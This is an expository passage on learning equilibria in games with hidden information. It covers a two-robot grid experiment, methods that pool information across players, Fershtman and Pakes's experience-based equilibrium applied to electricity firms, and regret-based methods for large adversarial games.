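The second test has two robots on a three-by-three grid with two walls. They must reach the same goal through a narrow passage within ten rounds, and each sees its true cell only a little over half the time. A robot gets 10 on arrival. In each round before that, it loses 1, or 5 if it shares a cell with the other robot. The table gives the two robots' total payoff after learning.

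| Readings remembered | Average total payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | about −19 |
| 2 | about 5.15 |
| 3 | about 5.32 |

The robots needed to remember one extra reading to reach the goal, and a third reading added little. The theory doesn't cover these results because filter stability fails. A robot that is certain it has arrived keeps that belief forever, while a less certain robot can still change its mind. Jordan and Kamgarpour also couldn't check whether the strategies are close to an equilibrium, because a best reply would have to consider about $2.8\times10^{15}$ histories. The high total payoff shows that the robots learned to cooperate, but one of them might still gain by deviating.

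### What sharing information buys

Other methods let players pool their data or rely on a central planner, and Jordan and Kamgarpour compare their work with two of these. Qinghua Liu, Csaba Szepesvári and Chi Jin showed in 2022 that players can learn an equilibrium from a modest amount of data when observations are informative, meaning that different states produce sufficiently different observations. But their method repeatedly calls a routine that computes equilibria, and no fast routine for this is known. In 2023, Xiangyu Liu and Kaiqing Zhang gave a quasi-polynomial method for players who have a common goal and informative observations. It works because the players share information.

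Both grow exponentially with the number of players. Suppose ten players each have two actions and two possible readings. There are then $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations per round, so a planner who tracks everyone's windows over three rounds must handle about $10^{18}$, while a player who tracks only its own window must handle $4^3 = 64$.

The two approaches also suit different games. Filter stability is easiest to guarantee when the state changes quickly and observations are noisy, while the methods that share information rely on observations precise enough to identify the state. Precision isn't enough without sharing, because players who see different things can hold conflicting beliefs even if each player's observations are precise. Sharing also leaves a problem in long games. Sang and Maheshwari point out that Liu and Zhang shorten the common information but not the private information,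 which keeps growing if the game has no last round.

### Equilibrium from experience

Economists who study real markets need to handle the case these theorems exclude, in which rivals' actions reveal lasting private information. Fershtman and Pakes (2012), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information: A Framework for Empirical Work*, avoid working out beliefs about that information, because a firm only needs to know what its actions have been worth in situations that look the same to it.

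Let $J$ be everything a firm keeps in memory, which is its own private state and some public information. A state of the game is the list of all firms' memories. An experience-based equilibrium consists of a strategy $a^*(J)$, a value $W(a\mid J)$ for each action, and a set $R$ of states that meet three conditions:

1. **Recurrence.** Once play is in $R$, it stays there and keeps returning to every state in $R$.
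2. **Optimality.** For every $J$ that occurs in $R$, the action $a^*(J)$ has the highest value.
3. **Consistency.** The value of that action matches what the firm experiences:

$$W(a^*\mid J)=\bar r(J)+\gamma\sum_{J'}p(J'\mid J)\,W\big(a^*(J')\mid J'\big).$$

Here $\bar r(J)$ is the firm's average profit when it holds $J$, and $p(J'\mid J)$ is how often $J'$ follows $J$. Both are long-run averages over equilibrium play. The firm's strategy is stationary in $J$. If rivals with high prices usually have high costs, the firm's average profit after seeing a high price already reflects this, so the firm never has to apply Bayes' rule to its rivals' costs.

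To compute such an equilibrium, Fershtman and Pakes simulate the market and let every firm learn at once by Q-learning, with its memory $J$ in place of the state. In each round, a firm takes the action with the highest current value and updates only that value. The values start far too high, so each action looks attractive until the firm has tried it and lowered its value. The simulation soon stops visiting states that equilibrium play never reaches, which reduces computation.

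As with the two Q-learners earlier, the values are not guaranteed to settle, so Fershtman and Pakes periodically stop the simulation to test them. They freeze the values, simulate a long stretch of play, and compare the stored value of each $J$ with the firms' new average there. Part of any difference is due to chance, so they subtract the variance that chance alone would produce. If the stored value is 12, the new average is 13 and that variance is 0.04, the estimated squared error is $1^2-0.04=0.96$, an error of about 8%. They average the squared errors over all memories, weighted by how often each comes up, and accept the result if the average is close to 0. Checking the consistency condition exactly would require summing over all possible next states, whose number increases very rapidly as the market grows.

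### Which memories a firm needs

Fershtman and Pakes apply the method to two electricity companies that decide each day which generators to run. Running a generator tends to raise its costs, and maintenance lowers them. A company sees whether its rival's generators are running, but not whether an idle one is being maintained. The date of a generator's last shutdown is a clue to its costs. But the rival chose that date partly by guessing the first company's costs from that company's earlier shutdowns, so the entire past can matter.

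One version of the model breaks this chain by having a regulator inspect all generators every few periods and announce their condition. A company then loses nothing by ignoring anything older than the last inspection, as long as its rival does the same. Two other versions limit what the companies remember. When they remembered which generators had been shut down in each of the last five periods, profits and maintenance were almost the same as with an inspection every five periods, although the companies had fewer than half as many situations to learn about. When they remembered only the time since each generator's last shutdown, the company with the small generators earned 36% more than in the inspection model, so this shorter summary changed how they competed. In both limited versions, a company might still gain by remembering more.

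In the inspection model, the companies shut generators down more often than a planner who cared about total welfare would, but did less maintenance. About half of the idle generators received no maintenance. Holding a generator back raises the price the others earn.

The computation took up to 200 million simulated rounds to pass a strict version of the test. A company that makes one decision a day would need more than 500,000 years to play that many rounds. Fershtman and Pakes present the equilibrium as something firms could reach by learning, but the algorithm is therefore more convincing as a way to compute the equilibrium than as a description of how firms reach it.

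### Beliefs that nobody tests

The consistency condition covers only actions that firms take. Suppose a shop earns 4 a week at its usual price, which is worth 40 in total at $\gamma=0.9$. It believes that holding a sale would start a price war and reduce the total to 35. In fact its rivals wouldn't notice a single sale, which would earn 7 that week and leave later earnings unchanged, for a total of $7+0.9\cdot40=43$. The shop never holds a sale, so it never finds this out, and all three conditions are met. Many patterns of behaviour can be equilibria in this way, each supported by different untested beliefs.

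Fershtman and Pakes propose a restricted version of the equilibrium. It requires a firm to have correct values for actions it doesn't take, if those actions lead only to situations that occur in equilibrium play. The shop's belief about the sale fails this requirement, because the week after an unnoticed sale looks like any other. To compute this version, the algorithm updates the value of every action at every step by simulating what would have happened, which makes it much slower. Firms also have to know enough about their market to work out the results of actions they don't take.

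That still leaves actions that lead out of the recurrent set, such as one that would start a real price war. Asker, Fershtman and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Framework for Analyzing Dynamic Procurement Auctions*, add a condition at the boundary of the set, where an untried action could take the game into states that firms never see. They report that this condition reduces the number of equilibria, but they don't claim that it leaves only one. They apply it to bidders whose private information carries over from one auction to the next. In the published version, *A computational framework for analyzing dynamic auctions* (2020), they argue that letting bidders share even strategically important information need not reduce welfare.

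Experience-based equilibrium has become a standard alternative in applied work. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) discusses it alongside oblivious equilibrium, in which firms ignore their rivals' current states, much as players do in a mean-field equilibrium.

### Large games with a last round

Researchers who want to play large games of hidden information well, such as poker or pursuit games, mostly don't look for a small state at all. Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, sort the current methods into three families:

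- **Double oracle.** Each side keeps a short list of strategies. The method solves the game restricted to these lists, adds a best reply for each side, and repeats.
- **Counterfactual regret minimisation.** A player tracks the regret for each action after each sequence of observations, and plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0.
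- **Policy gradients.** A neural network chooses the actions, and training raises the probability of those that did better than expected. Aggarwal and How cite a 2026 example that uses proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each change small.

Aggarwal and How's own method belongs to the first family. In their game, a blue team searches a network for a flag, and a red team that knows where the flag is defends it. If blue believes that three locations have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, an equilibrium strategy for these numbers can do badly when red actually hides the flag in the third location 95% of the time. Their method instead minimises blue's largest regret over the locations that aren't too unlikely, where regret is the shortfall from what blue could achieve if it knew the location. In their experiments, blue did much better in the worst case with this method than with the usual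 equilibrium.

None of these strategies is stationary in the sense of applying a fixed rule to a small state. Blue acts on everything it has observed since the start, and the game ends after a set number of moves, 16 in one of the maps. Even a player with a perfect summary of the evidence would need to track how many moves remain, because a detour to check an unlikely location may be worthwhile with fifteen moves left but pointless with two.
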